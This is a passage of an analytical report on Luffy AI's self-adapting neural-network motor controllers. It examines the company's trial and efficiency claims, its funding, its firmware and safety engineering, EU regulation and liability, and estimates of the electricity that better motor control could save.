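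Luffy also does not disclose what limits the growth of the weights, whether an operator can freeze them, or whether the drive keeps them when the power goes off, all of which would matter to a manufacturer. If the drive loses the adapted weights, the motor has to adapt again every time it restarts, but if the drive keeps them, the motor could restart with weights suited to a load that has since been replaced. Luffy has not described a fallback controller for either case.

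### The damaged drone

Luffy's drone demonstration comes closest to testing whether plasticity works as intended. IoT Insider reports that a drone with the company's controller kept flying after being damaged, and that the controller adapted to the changes in weight and balance as they happened.

The interview doesn't specify the kind of drone, the damage, the number of flights or how well the drone flew afterwards. It also doesn't compare the drone's controller with an ordinary flight controller, which can cope with some damage too. For example, if a four-rotor drone loses part of its casing on one side, the other side is now heavier and needs a little more thrust to keep the drone level. A controller with an integral term supplies this thrust automatically, with no change in its gains.

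A broken propeller is a harder test. If a rotor produces only half its usual thrust at a given speed, corrections made through it have half their usual effect, and the controller's gains may no longer suit the aircraft. An adaptive controller could have an advantage here. To measure it, Luffy would need to fly the same drone with the same damage under a well-tuned conventional controller, and again under its own network with the weights frozen. If the drone also stayed in the air with the frozen network, the network's training would explain the result rather than its plasticity.

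### The Surface Generation moulding tool

The only trial for which Luffy gives several figures concerns heat. Surface Generation builds specialised tooling for injection and compression moulding machines. Its tools divide the surface of a mould into many small heating zones, or "pixels", so that different parts of a difficult shape can follow different temperatures. Luffy reports three results:

- 10% better energy efficiency
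- 33% less compressed air
- 40% better temperature tolerance

The zones are hard to control because they share one piece of metal, so heat from one spreads to its neighbours. If each zone has its own simple controller, a neighbouring zone's controller responds only after that zone has started to warm, and its correction then affects the first zone. A tool may also have to follow hundreds of different temperature programmes. According to CompositesWorld, the controller in tools of this type varies both the heater power and the flow of compressed air in each zone.

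Better coordination could plausibly save both electricity and air. A zone that overshoots its target temperature wastes heat and may then need extra air to cool it. A controller trained on a model of the whole tool could allow for heat from neighbouring zones in advance. But a conventional predictive controller with a good model of the tool could do the same without needing to learn during operation. The results may therefore be due more to modelling the whole tool than to plasticity.

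Luffy does not identify the controller that it replaced, which makes the size of the improvement hard to interpret. It also leaves out the number of zones, the parts moulded, the length of the trial and who took the measurements. All three percentages have more than one possible meaning:

| Reported result | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10% better energy efficiency | The same electricity makes 10% more parts, so each part takes 9% less | Each part takes 10% less electricity |
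| 33% less compressed air | The saving at the compressor is part of the 10% | The saving at the compressor is additional |
| 40% better temperature tolerance | A range of ±5 °C narrows to ±3 °C | A range of ±5 °C narrows to about ±3.6 °C |

Whether the 10% saving includes the compressor's electricity could make the largest difference. Suppose a tool's heaters use 80 units of electricity per part and its compressor uses 20. If the compressor's use falls in proportion to the air, a third less air saves about 6.6 units. If the 10% covers both, the total saving is 10 units, so the heaters save only 3.4, or about 4% of their previous use. If it covers the heaters alone, they save 8 units and the total saving is 14.6.

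Carr told IoT Insider that energy efficiency in injection moulding had improved by "nearly 10%", with less manual tuning. This is probably the same trial. Built In's *Luffy AI*, a company profile, describes a controller that Luffy had just installed in a composites process at an unnamed British manufacturer, and reports better temperature control, shorter calibration and higher throughput. That also sounds like Surface Generation, so the three accounts may well describe one success.

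Even if the figures are accurate, they would not carry over to motors. A mould heats and cools repeatedly, so bad control wastes heat in every cycle. A pump running at a steady speed has no similar loss for a better speed controller to remove. A motor controller also has less time to respond, because a drive's speed loop has a millisecond, while a heavy metal mould changes temperature over seconds or minutes.

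### Results on electric motors

No measurements from a motor under Luffy's control appear to be public. In July 2026 Carr said that the company had "already proven what's possible with AI motor control", according to Young, whose article contains no measurements. The Next Web was more cautious about the same announcement, writing that the company's ambition depends on whether a self-tuning motor can be shown to work in a real factory rather than in simulation.

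Luffy may have good results that it shares only with customers. Manufacturers often ask suppliers to keep pilots confidential, and a company about to negotiate sales has little reason to publish its test data. But without revealing the learning rule, Luffy could publish a short report that names the motor and load, describes the conventional drive's tuning, and gives the speed error, settling time and electricity use for both controllers before and after a change in load. Without this information, outsiders can judge whether Luffy's approach is feasible but not whether it works better than a drive with a good autotune routine.

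### "Up to 400 times" more efficient

Luffy's best-known claim is that its technology is up to 400 times more efficient than traditional deep learning. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers, usually trained by gradient descent on large datasets. In the IoT Insider interview, Carr made clear that the comparison is about computing. He gave a range of 100 to 400 times and said this efficiency let a controller run on a fraction of one processor core in a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

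Luffy does not say which deep-learning model it used for the comparison, what the task was, or whether the two controllers performed equally well. "Efficiency" could refer to memory, calculations per update, electricity per update or the work needed for training. On its technology page, the company mentions both computational efficiency and efficient use of training data, but does not give separate figures for them.

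Almost any ratio is possible, depending on the baseline. The table compares the number of multiplications per update in other controllers with the about 500 needed by the illustrative 84-connection network, which is not Luffy's design.

| Baseline | Multiplications per update | The plastic network needs |
|---|---|---|
| PI controller | About 3 | About 170 times as many |
| Fixed network with the same connections | 84 | About 6 times as many |
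| Fixed network with 200,000 weights | 200,000 | 400 times fewer |
| Best network in Schenke's simulated search | About 2.8 million | About 5,600 times fewer |

A factor of 400 is therefore easy to believe if the comparison is with a fairly large network, and it supports the claim that Luffy's software can fit on existing chips. It is weaker evidence of a better method, because a fixed network can also be small. The plastic network needs far more computation than the controller that most drives already use. The extra computation would be worthwhile if the motor ran better, but the 400-times figure doesn't measure motor performance.

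Press coverage in July 2026 made the 400-times figure easier to misunderstand. The Next Web kept the comparison with traditional deep learning, but Young's article describes the networks as up to 400 times more efficient than "traditional approaches" once they are refined in the real world, and soon afterwards discusses the electricity that motors consume. A reader could easily conclude that the motors themselves become 400 times more efficient.

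That would be physically impossible, because if a motor already turns 90% of its electricity into mechanical power, perfect control could raise its efficiency by a factor of 1.11 at most. More efficient computing wouldn't save much electricity in a drive either. The drive's microcontroller typically draws about a watt or less, while the 30-kilowatt ABB motor draws more than 30,000 watts at full load. Eliminating the chip's consumption would save about 0.003% of the total.

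## The July 2026 funding round and the steps from pilots to sales

BGF, a British investment company, led the £8.1 million round that Luffy AI announced on 7 July 2026. MIG Capital also invested in Luffy for the first time, and four existing backers put in more money. Three of MIG's funds together contributed £1.5 million, nearly a fifth of the total, according to *Luffy AI Raises 8.1 Million Pounds* (Nemitz, 2026). The other investors have not disclosed how they split the remaining £6.6 million.

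| Investor | What it is | History with Luffy |
|---|---|---|
| BGF | British investor that takes minority stakes in growing companies | New |
| MIG Capital | Munich venture firm specialising in new technology | New |
| Bow Capital | Californian venture firm | Existing investor |
| Chrysalix | Canadian venture firm that backs technology for heavy industry | Seed investment in 2022 |
| Momenta | Venture firm specialising in industry | Led the 2024 investment |
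| UKI2S | Government-backed seed fund for companies that grow out of public research | First invested when Luffy was about a year old |

British banks set up BGF in 2011, and it has since invested more than £5 billion, according to F4's *BGF Activity*. UKI2S, the smallest of the six, first invested just over £200,000 in Luffy, which planned to spend the money on its core software and on hiring researchers, according to the law firm Harper James.

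BGF and MIG gave different reasons for investing. Kate Ronayne of BGF said Luffy's technology makes customers less reliant on specialist engineers. Nicolas Rose-André of MIG emphasised how little data and computing the networks need, and called the opportunity to save electricity "enormous". Luffy could support BGF's argument by timing how long it takes to commission a drive with and without its software. To support MIG's argument about electricity, it would need meter readings from motors in use.

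Ronayne also told Young that Luffy had taken "impressive steps to validate" its technology, but did not describe them. The investors may have seen confidential test results. The Next Web points out that Luffy did not disclose its valuation or revenue. No customers were named in the announcement.

### What the company accounts add

Luffy's filings at Companies House, the British company register, give some idea of its size before the round. The company dates from 19 November 2018, though it usually gives its founding year as 2019. Endole's *Luffy Ai Limited*, which republishes data from the register, gives the figures for the end of 2024 and the change from a year earlier.

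| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | £0.21 million | £2.87 million |
| Total liabilities | £0.50 million | £0.11 million |
| Net assets | £0.06 million | £3.28 million |
| Employees | 11 | 16 |

Momenta did not disclose the size of its 2024 investment, but these figures help to estimate it. Luffy's net assets rose by £3.2 million that year, and it issued new shares on 8 August. Unless Luffy made a profit, investors must have put in at least £3.2 million, some of it perhaps by converting earlier loans into shares. The 2026 round would then be at most two and a half times as large as the 2024 investment. Luffy issued more shares on 9 May 2025.

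The accounts omit turnover, as small British companies may do in their public filings. The accounts for 2025 were due by 30 September 2026.

£8.1 million is a lot of money for a company of this size. If each employee costs £100,000 a year including overheads, it would pay for about 40 people for two years. That could cover a series of trials and the engineering for one or two drive manufacturers, but probably not a sales and service network in many countries.

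### Other rounds

Luffy's £8.1 million round was worth about $11 million at $1.35 to the pound. Other companies that apply AI to physical equipment have raised much more, though mostly at a later stage or for a different kind of product.

| Company | Round | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Luffy AI | £8.1 million Series A, 2026 | Adaptive networks inside motor drives |
| Stanhope AI | $8 million seed, 2026 | Brain-inspired adaptive AI for machines |
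| Phaidra | $50 million Series B, 2025 | AI control of cooling in data centres |
| PassiveLogic | $74 million Series C, 2025 | Control systems for buildings, using digital twins |
| BrightAI | $51 million Series A, 2025 | Sensors and AI for monitoring infrastructure |
| Advanced Electric Machines | £23 million Series A, 2023 | Electric motors without rare-earth magnets |

Stanhope is the closest to Luffy in size and approach. In *Stanhope AI Raises $8M as “Real World AI Model” Gains Momentum*, its investor Paladin Capital Group describes Stanhope as a London company developing adaptive AI for the physical world.

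Phaidra and PassiveLogic work at a higher level than Luffy. Their software decides how much cooling or ventilation a site needs, and ordinary drives then run the pumps and fans at the required speeds. The software has seconds or minutes for each decision and can run on a full-sized computer. One large data centre can save enough on electricity to pay for months of custom engineering, but a single factory pump rarely can. Luffy therefore needs a product that works on many motors with little extra engineering for each.

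BrightAI mainly helps customers find faults and plan repairs. Advanced Electric Machines changes the motor itself, so a factory has to buy new equipment to benefit. Luffy's software could in principle control motors that are already installed, if their drives can accept it.

### From a pilot to a dependable product

Luffy plans to turn its pilots into partnerships with large industrial brands. According to FinSMEs' *Luffy AI Receives Investment from Chrysalix Venture Capital* (2022), the company was already planning to spend its seed money on commercial trials, its core technology and product improvements over the following 18 months.

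Luffy has not published a trial procedure. A cautious one might go like this:

1. The network receives live measurements while the conventional controller runs the motor. Engineers check that its outputs look sensible.
2. The network takes control within narrow limits. If the speed starts to oscillate, the drive returns to its last good settings.
3. The network and a well-tuned conventional controller take turns, perhaps a week each, so that both experience similar weather, production and wear.
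4. Ordinary customers install the product without Luffy's staff on site.

Engineers would learn less from the first step with a plastic network than with a fixed one. While another controller runs the motor, the network gets no feedback on its own outputs, so its weights may adapt to the other controller's behaviour. The step would show whether the software runs on time and reads the sensors correctly, but not whether it can control the motor.

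Small pilots also can't rule out rare failures. If 100 drives run for a year without a serious fault, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about three faults per 100 drives a year. At that rate, 100,000 drives would still have 3,000 serious faults a year. A pilot on a few dozen motors can show that the controller is useful, but a manufacturer would need far more running time, or a strict limit on what the network can do, before shipping it widely.

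### Getting into the firmware

Luffy AI offers its smallest networks as firmware, the permanent software on a device's chip. Drive makers rarely let outsiders change the code that runs their control loops, so Luffy would need their cooperation. Luffy's engineers would have to adapt the network to each family of chips, show that it always finishes computing within the control cycle, and repeat the tests whenever the surrounding firmware changes. A factory may use a drive for 15 years or more, so the drive maker would also want Luffy, which has perhaps a few dozen employees, to promise long-term support.

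Saving the adapted weights too often can also wear out a drive's memory. The flash memory in a typical microcontroller lasts for roughly 10,000 to 100,000 rewrites. A drive that saved its weights to the same place every minute would reach 100,000 rewrites in 69 days. Saving once a day would use only 3,650 rewrites in ten years, but a power cut could then erase up to a day's adaptation.

Plasticity also complicates customer support, because two drives with the same model number and firmware would behave increasingly differently over time. If one began to oscillate, an engineer would need a copy of its weights from that moment to reproduce the fault, so the drive would have to record them regularly.

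### Cybersecurity

A neural network that runs without the cloud gives attackers fewer ways in, but many drives are still connected to the factory's network. Manufacturers can digitally sign ordinary firmware so that the drive can detect any change to the code, but a signature made during manufacturing cannot cover weights that are meant to change later.

An attacker might be able to corrupt the network by feeding it false sensor readings, without altering the weights directly. False readings can mislead any controller while they last, but a plastic network could also learn from them and keep performing badly after the readings return to normal. Sensible protections would include fixed limits on the network's output, checks that compare sensors with each other, and a way to restore the original weights. Similar protections would help against a faulty sensor, which is a more likely problem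 in most factories.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 legally requires products with digital components to be secure. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and from 11 December 2027 most of the Act's other requirements apply. A drive maker using Luffy's algorithm would need Luffy's help to comply, since it could not easily fix a security flaw in another company's secret algorithm.

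### Drive makers or factories

Luffy can sell to drive manufacturers, which would include its software in their products, or directly to factories. Creative Destruction Lab's profile describes an early focus on equipment makers and their main suppliers. The Nano networks, which run inside the drive, suit sales to these companies. Luffy can install the larger Micro networks on a separate factory controller without changing the drives' firmware.

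| | Through drive makers | Directly to factories |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the drive's speed loop | Yes, if the manufacturer agrees | Usually only through the settings and targets the drive exposes |
| Work before the first sale | Long technical and safety review | One site trial |
| Work for each extra motor | Little | Installation and support |
| Contact with the end customer | Mostly through the manufacturer | Direct |
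| Main business risk | Dependence on a few large partners | Too much custom engineering |

Suppose, using invented figures, that Luffy earned £5 for every drive a manufacturer sold and £5,000 for every factory installation. A manufacturer selling 200,000 drives a year would bring in £1 million, as much as 200 factory installations. The factory work would need many more of Luffy's engineers, but it could start sooner and produce the measurements a drive maker would want. A sensible plan might therefore be to collect evidence through direct sales to factories and grow through partnerships with drive makers.

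Drive makers are also potential competitors. Danfoss already says its drives will "automatically self-tune" to any motor a customer connects. That means tuning to the motor rather than to a changing load, which leaves room for Luffy's product, but a buyer may not notice the difference. Danfoss also advertises AI that runs inside its drives, without the cloud, to warn when maintenance is needed. Because drive makers can develop and sell their own AI features, Luffy has to offer something they cannot easily build.

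Some drive manufacturers, including Danfoss, sell commissioning as a service, and a drive that commissions itself would reduce that income. But it could also win customers who have no engineers, or free the manufacturer's staff for more complicated sites.

### How a drive stops safely

Industrial drives commonly have a safety function called safe torque off, which cuts the motor's torque by blocking the signals that switch the inverter's transistors. It uses dedicated circuits, usually two, so that one fault cannot disable it. It does not depend on the speed controller, so it would still work if an adaptive network were producing nonsensical output.

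However, safe torque off does not brake the motor. For example, a load with a moment of inertia of 1 kg·m² might be turning at 1,475 revolutions per minute (154 radians per second) against 10 newton-metres of friction. Without motor torque, it would take 154 × 1 / 10, or about 15 seconds, to stop. A hoist needs a mechanical brake because its load would otherwise fall.

Another function, safe stop 1, slows the motor and then applies safe torque off. In the simplest version, the ordinary speed controller does the braking and a separate timer cuts the torque after a fixed delay. If an adaptive controller brakes badly, the timer still cuts the torque, but the machine may be moving faster at that point than its designer expected. The designer could avoid this by switching back to fixed, tested gains for every emergency stop.

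Some drives also have a separate monitor that stops the motor if it exceeds a safe speed. An oscillating network would trip this monitor and halt production, which is expensive but much better than an injury. These functions don't prevent all equipment damage. A pump that keeps changing speed can damage pipes with pressure surges while staying well below its speed limit.

### When the EU Machinery Regulation applies

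The EU's new Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive. Its starting date was originally 14 January 2027, but a correction moved it to 20 January, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy. The *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023), from the safety-equipment maker Pilz, gives the same date.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) excludes electric motors and low-voltage control gear sold on their own if other EU rules on electrical equipment already cover them. A typical factory drive probably counts as control gear. The regulation does cover a complete conveyor or pumping machine, because it applies to assemblies of linked parts, at least one of them moving, that have a drive system and a specific purpose. The machine's manufacturer therefore has to assess the risks of the whole machine, including its controller.

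Software faces stricter rules only if it performs a safety function, meaning one that protects people from a hazard. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that an independent body must assess. One is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning, and another covers similar systems built into a machine. Luffy's networks fit that description well because they are designed to keep changing, but ordinary speed control is not normally a safety function.

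| Use of the network | Independent assessment? |
|---|---|
| Tunes a pump's speed, with a separate safe torque off | Probably not |
| Sold separately to keep a machine at a safe speed when people are near | Yes |
| Built into a machine for the same safety purpose | Yes, for that system |
| Performs a safety function with weights frozen before sale | Open to argument |

The wording is least clear for a network with frozen weights, whose behaviour came from machine learning but no longer evolves. Luffy can avoid the question by leaving safety functions to conventional circuits, which is also the better engineering choice. The European Commission can add categories to the list or move them, for reasons that include uncertainty about how to assess a new technology's risks.

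The regulation's general safety requirements, as adopted in 2023, apply even to products that stay off the list. They cover control systems with self-evolving behaviour that operate with varying levels of autonomy. Such a system must not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. Lawyers could dispute whether a small speed controller has enough autonomy to count, but a manufacturer would still be wise to include output limits and a way to freeze or reset the network.

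Under the regulation, a digital change, such as adding the software to an existing machine, can be a "substantial modification" if the original manufacturer did not plan for it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require certain additional protection. Whoever makes such a change takes on a manufacturer's duties. A software update that changes only a fan's efficiency is unlikely to qualify, but one that lets a conveyor start much more abruptly might. Changes to the software's weights that the manufacturer designed and assessed from the start would not count as unplanned.

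### The July 2026 change to the AI rules

Until July 2026, machinery makers also faced the prospect of separate requirements under the EU's AI Act. On 24 July, the EU published the Digital Omnibus on AI (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The law took effect three days later and changed both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German commission on workplace safety and technical standards, explains that requirements for high-risk AI in machinery will now appear only in the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission still has to write them. The IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* says the change is meant to avoid certifying the same machine twice. This should simplify compliance for Luffy's customers, but a company designing a drive in late 2026 cannot yet be sure of the final requirements.

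Technical standards usually fill in such details, and a product that meets the EU's officially recognised standards is presumed to comply. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current standards until the new ones appear, and to take account of the latest science and technology to avoid liability.

### Who is responsible for a controller that changes itself

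If an adaptive controller injures someone, the case could involve Luffy as well as the drive maker, the machine's builder and the factory that ran it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person can claim against the maker of a defective machine or the maker of a defective component in it. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effects of its ability to keep learning after sale, so Luffy and its partners could not escape responsibility just by arguing that the network was sound when sold.

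The directive does not cover damage to property used only for business, so who pays for a ruined pump or a day's lost production would depend largely on contracts. Drive makers would probably ask Luffy to accept some of that risk. Luffy had £3.3 million in net assets before its latest round and share issue, so a large claim could be serious, and its partners may also want it to carry insurance.

A record of the network's weights, inputs and outputs would help settle disputes over faults. Without one, it may be impossible to tell whether a fault came from Luffy's learning rule, a bad sensor, the drive maker's integration or a load outside the agreed range. Setting that range in the contract would give all sides a basis for dividing responsibility.

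### Since the announcement

Luffy appears to have announced no partnership, product or test result between the funding round and early December 2026. Five months is a short time to negotiate with a large manufacturer and test new firmware, so the lack of news is weak evidence about the company's progress. A contract with a named drive maker would be stronger evidence than another general statement about successful pilots, especially if the manufacturer put the network in a product that customers could buy and test.

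## How much electricity self-tuning motors could save

Luffy AI has published no figure for the electricity its software saves on motors. Tech.eu lists better energy efficiency among the intended benefits but gives no number. The case for energy savings instead rests on how much electricity motors use in total. According to The Next Web, electric motors consume around half the world's electricity and most run inefficiently. The article gives no source for either claim.

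### Half the world's electricity

The share comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation that collects energy statistics and advises governments. Waide and Brunner (2011) estimated in an IEA working paper, *Energy-Efficiency Policy Opportunities for Electric Motor-Driven Systems*, that motor systems used 43% to 46% of all electricity, based mainly on 2006 data. IEA (2016) built a new model and estimated the share at 53% for 2014, or about 10,500 terawatt-hours (TWh, billions of kilowatt-hours).

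The newest figure comes from 4E EMSA (2025), a research programme on motor systems under the IEA. The programme estimates that these systems used 13,462 TWh in 2023, again 53% of the total.

| Sector | Electricity used by motor systems, 2023 | Share of the sector's electricity | Share of world electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 7,740 TWh | 72% | 31% |
| Buildings | 4,597 TWh | 36% | 18% |
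| Agriculture | 702 TWh | 87% | 3% |
| Transport | 423 TWh | 86% | 2% |

"Around half" is therefore right for all motors together, including those in refrigerators, air conditioners, trains and electric cars, but IoT Insider applies it to industrial motors alone, which use less than a third. The figure also covers all the electricity that motors take in, not just what they waste, and they turn most of it into mechanical power.

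### Where the waste is

Electric motors are "already fairly efficient", according to the IEA. In its example of a typical fixed-speed system, the motor converts 95% of its electricity into mechanical power. The pump or fan, the throttle that restricts its flow and the rest of the system then each pass on only 68% to 77% of the energy they receive. Multiplying the four efficiencies gives an overall efficiency of 36%. An improved system does the same work with half the electricity. Its motor is only one percentage point more efficient, and most of the saving comes from removing the throttle and using a better pump and pipes.

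Efficiency standards have already improved motors. An international scale runs from IE1 (standard) to IE4 (super premium), and many countries ban the sale of motors below a certain class. The EU has required IE3 for most new industrial motors since 2015, at first allowing IE2 for motors with a drive. By 2016 such rules covered about 90% of industrial motors sold worldwide, but the IEA expected them to save only about 2% of the electricity used by industrial motor systems by 2040. Waide and Brunner estimated that the best available motors would save 4% to 5% of motor electricity, and improvements to the rest of the system another 15% to 25%. 4E EMSA (2026) still puts the total potential saving at 20% to 30%.

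Much of this potential exists because most industrial motors lack drives. Analog Devices' estimate that one in six has a drive comes from a 2021 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory survey of the United States. New Energy World's *‘Intelligent’ electric motor boosts industrial energy efficiency* (2025) reports a similar industry figure, that about 85% of industrial pumps and fans run at fixed speed. Both figures count motors, and the share of electricity that passes through drives could be higher because plants have the most reason to fit drives to their largest motors.

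Most motor systems are inefficient, but the motors themselves cause only a small part of the waste. A plant can reduce it by adding a drive where there is none, running an existing drive at a lower speed or pressure, or controlling the motor better at the same output. Luffy's software runs inside a drive, so it can directly help only with the last two.

### Fitting a drive

A fan's airflow is proportional to its speed, and the pressure needed to push air through a given set of ducts is proportional to the square of the flow. Power is flow multiplied by pressure, so it varies with the cube of the speed:

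power at 80% speed = 0.8 × 0.8² = 0.8³ = 0.512, or about 51% of full power

A small reduction in speed therefore saves a lot. ASHE's *Install Variable Frequency Drives on Pumps and Motors* (2022), a guide for hospital engineers, gives a saving of 27% at 90% of full speed.

Savings in practice are usually smaller than the cube law suggests. A damper that cuts a fan's airflow to 80% also reduces its power use somewhat, so replacing the damper with a drive saves less than 49%. Waide and Brunner put the drive's own losses at 2% to 5% at full speed and torque, and 10% to 30% when both are at a quarter of their rated values. The IEA estimates that replacing a throttle with a drive raises the efficiency of a standard system with a varying load by 15% to 35%. If those are relative increases, they cut electricity use by 13% to 26%. Adding a drive to a motor that always has to run at full output slightly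 increases electricity use because of the drive's losses.

Pumps that lift water to a height also save less. Some of the pressure overcomes friction in the pipes, and this part falls with the square of the flow, as it does in a duct. The rest supports the weight of the water and stays the same at any flow. If lifting accounts for half the pressure at full flow, then at 80% flow the pump needs 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.82 of the full pressure and 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.66 of the full power. The table assumes that the pump's efficiency doesn't change.

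| Share of full-flow pressure used for lifting | Power at 80% flow | Energy per cubic metre of water |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 64% |
| Half | 66% | 82% |
| All | 80% | 100% |

In the last row, the pump uses a fifth less power but moves a fifth less water, so it uses the same energy per cubic metre. If it slows too much, the water stops reaching the top. This matters for wastewater, one of Luffy's markets, because many sewage pumps mainly lift sewage uphill. A conveyor's torque depends little on speed, so its power falls roughly in proportion to speed rather than to its cube.

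### Choosing a better target

Once a motor has a drive, someone has to decide how fast to run it. If a pump holds a pipe at 4 bar when 3.6 would do, lowering the target saves 10% of the pumping power at the same flow. But the motor's speed and current alone may not show that 3.6 bar is enough. The controller might also need readings from a pressure sensor at the far end of the pipe, or the positions of the valves.

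Luffy's software could deliver this saving if it had that information and were allowed to change the pressure target. It would have competition, because Waide and Brunner describe a 2009 pump whose drive already adjusted its own pressure target.

The best field evidence on such savings is a set of case studies in *Digitalisation in electric motor systems* (Werle, Bennich and colleagues, 2024). The table lists the five that involve controlling pumps, fans or compressors.

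| Site | Starting point | Change | Electricity saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch sewage company | Five 300 kW air blowers, all with drives | Monitoring of the motors' current and voltage | 5% |
| Yorkshire Water | Pumps with fixed targets | Targets closer to the pumps' most efficient speeds | Up to 15%, expected |
| Coca-Cola HBC, Austria | Only some fans with drives, all at full load outside production | More drives, and half load when machines are off | 15% |
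| Hamilton, Switzerland | Air compressors that switched on and off | Drives on some compressors, with joint control | 16% |
| IKEA, Sweden | Cold-store chillers that nobody had optimised | Better control, with more cooling at night | 20% |

The Dutch site is the closest to what Luffy proposes, because every motor already had a drive. Annual consumption fell from 6.0 to 5.7 gigawatt-hours after the company installed monitoring that looks for faults and inefficient operation. A year with less sewage to treat could produce the same drop, so two annual totals are not strong evidence. Yorkshire Water's 15% was a forecast for a project running from 2023 to 2025. All the measured savings above 5% involved new drives or a system that had been running badly, and Werle and colleagues conclude that savings are typically higher in systems that nobody has optimised before.

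### Better control at the same output

Suppose the speed and pressure are already right. A motor that is 92% efficient turns 92 of every 100 units of electricity into mechanical power and loses 8 as heat. If better control cut those losses by a quarter, the motor would need 98 units instead of 100, a saving of 2%.

Software can affect only some of the losses. It can change the currents that heat the windings, the magnetic field that heats the iron core, and how often the drive's transistors switch, but it cannot reduce friction in the bearings.

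The main opportunity is at light load, where many drives already weaken the magnetic field automatically. For example, in an induction motor at full load, the current that maintains the field and the current that produces torque might cause equal losses. Each loss varies with the square of its current. At a quarter of full torque, with the field still at full strength, the torque current's losses fall to a sixteenth and the field current's losses stay the same, so the two together are 53% of their full-load total. If the drive halves the field, the torque current has to double to produce the same torque. Each current's losses are then a quarter of their full-load value, so the total falls to 25%.

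The next table applies this to the 92% efficient motor at constant speed, assuming 6 of its 8 units of loss depend on the two currents and the other 2 are fixed.

| Torque | Losses with full field | Losses with the best field | Electricity saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0% |
| Half | 5.8 | 5.0 | 1.4% |
| A quarter | 5.2 | 3.5 | 6% |

A fan at 80% speed still needs 64% of full torque, so in this model it would save less than 1%. Only savings beyond those from the drive's own field reduction would be due to Luffy's software. A learned controller can also increase losses, as Schenke's did by supplying current that produced no torque.

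Better tuning of the speed loop saves little by itself. If a badly tuned controller lets a fan's speed swing 10% above and below its target, the fan uses 1.5% more power on average than it would at a steady speed, according to the cube law. With a 5% swing, it uses 0.4% more. Most pumps and fans run more steadily than that.

Tuning could help more by making a lower target safe. Suppose a process needs at least 3.6 bar and the pressure swings by 0.4 bar either way, so the operator sets the target at 4.0. A controller that kept the swing to 0.1 bar would allow a target of 3.7, which saves 7.5% of the pumping power at the same flow. This is probably the best energy argument for a self-tuning controller, since a well-tuned loop can lose accuracy when the system around it changes. The saving occurs only where the swings are large and someone then lowers the target.

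### Laboratory results

A recent laboratory study reports much larger savings. *Development and evaluation of an AI-based method for improving the energy efficiency* (Abdykadyrov, Kuttybayeva and colleagues, 2026) describes using machine learning to choose settings for a motor and its inverter while leaving the conventional control loops in place. The researchers tested four loads at six supply frequencies. In the least efficient condition, overall efficiency rose from 78.3% to 90.2%, and consumption fell from 118 to 88 kilowatt-hours.

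These two results don't agree. The rise in efficiency would cut consumption by 13% for the same mechanical output, but a fall from 118 to 88 is 25%. The motor may have done less work in the optimised condition, especially as its load also varied less. The starting efficiency was also unusually low. Compared with the study's ordinary baseline of 85.5%, an efficiency of 90.2% saves about 5%. Abdykadyrov and colleagues tested a single motor and inverter, mainly at steady speeds and loads.

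Drives & Controls reports an even bolder claim from AC Kinetics, which also sells control algorithms. In the company's tests, based on a US city-driving cycle, motors with its software used half the energy of conventional drive systems. Better control of the same motor could achieve that only if the conventional system wasted at least half its electricity. Such waste is possible at very light loads but unlikely for a correctly sized industrial pump.

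New hardware can save more electricity. GSA, the agency that manages US government buildings, cites a test in which a different type of 1.5-horsepower motor used 33% less electricity than a standard induction motor with a drive. Small induction motors are less efficient than large ones, so there was more room for improvement, but software alone could not have achieved this saving.

### The 2% to 6% figure

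According to IoT Insider, the IEA estimates that AI in industrial devices could save 2% to 6% of energy "across sectors such as heating, ventilation, and pumping". *Energy and AI* (IEA, 2025) gives the same range, but for energy-intensive industries such as steel, cement and paper. The savings are a share of all the energy these industries use, including the fuel for their furnaces.

The software behind the estimate also works differently from Luffy's. It typically analyses a long history of sensor data and adjusts a whole production process. ArcelorMittal saved 3% this way at a steelworks in Luxembourg, and a cement plant in Czechia saved 2.2%. Neither result shows how much a plant would save by installing a better motor controller without changing its process.

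For light industry, such as electronics and machinery, IEA's *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* gives a higher figure of 8% by 2035. It assumes that companies widely adopt existing AI applications and overcome many current barriers. The savings come from optimising whole factories, which can include choosing smaller motors and turning heating and cooling down at certain times. The 2% to 6% range is therefore similar to the possible savings from better motor control only by coincidence.

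### Estimates for one motor and one country

An example from Danfoss assumes that a 22-kilowatt pump or fan runs all year at one site, the motor is 94% efficient, the drive is 98% efficient, and electricity costs €0.36 per kilowatt-hour. Without a drive and at full load, the motor uses 22 / 0.94 × 8,760, or about 205,000 kilowatt-hours a year. With a drive and an average speed 10% lower, it uses about 152,500 kilowatt-hours, if power varies with the cube of speed.

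The table calculates the two software savings from that second figure. The calculations use the 5% from the Dutch blowers and a generous assumption that better control removes a quarter of the losses in the motor and drive.

| Change | Saving | Kilowatt-hours a year | Value a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a drive and reduce speed by 10% | 26% | 52,500 | €18,900 |
| Choose a better target | 5% | 7,600 | €2,700 |
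| Control the motor better at the same output | 2% | 3,000 | €1,100 |

The electricity price is high. At the €0.20 the Dutch sewage company paid, the last saving would be worth about €600, or about €150 if the drive already reduces the field well and only a 0.5% saving remains.

If a country's industry uses 100 TWh of electricity a year, its motor systems use 72 TWh at the world average of 72%. If pumps and fans account for 40% of this, or 28.8 TWh, and a quarter of that electricity already passes through drives, Luffy's software could control the motors that use 7.2 TWh but not those that use the other 21.6 TWh.

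| Change | Electricity affected | Saving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
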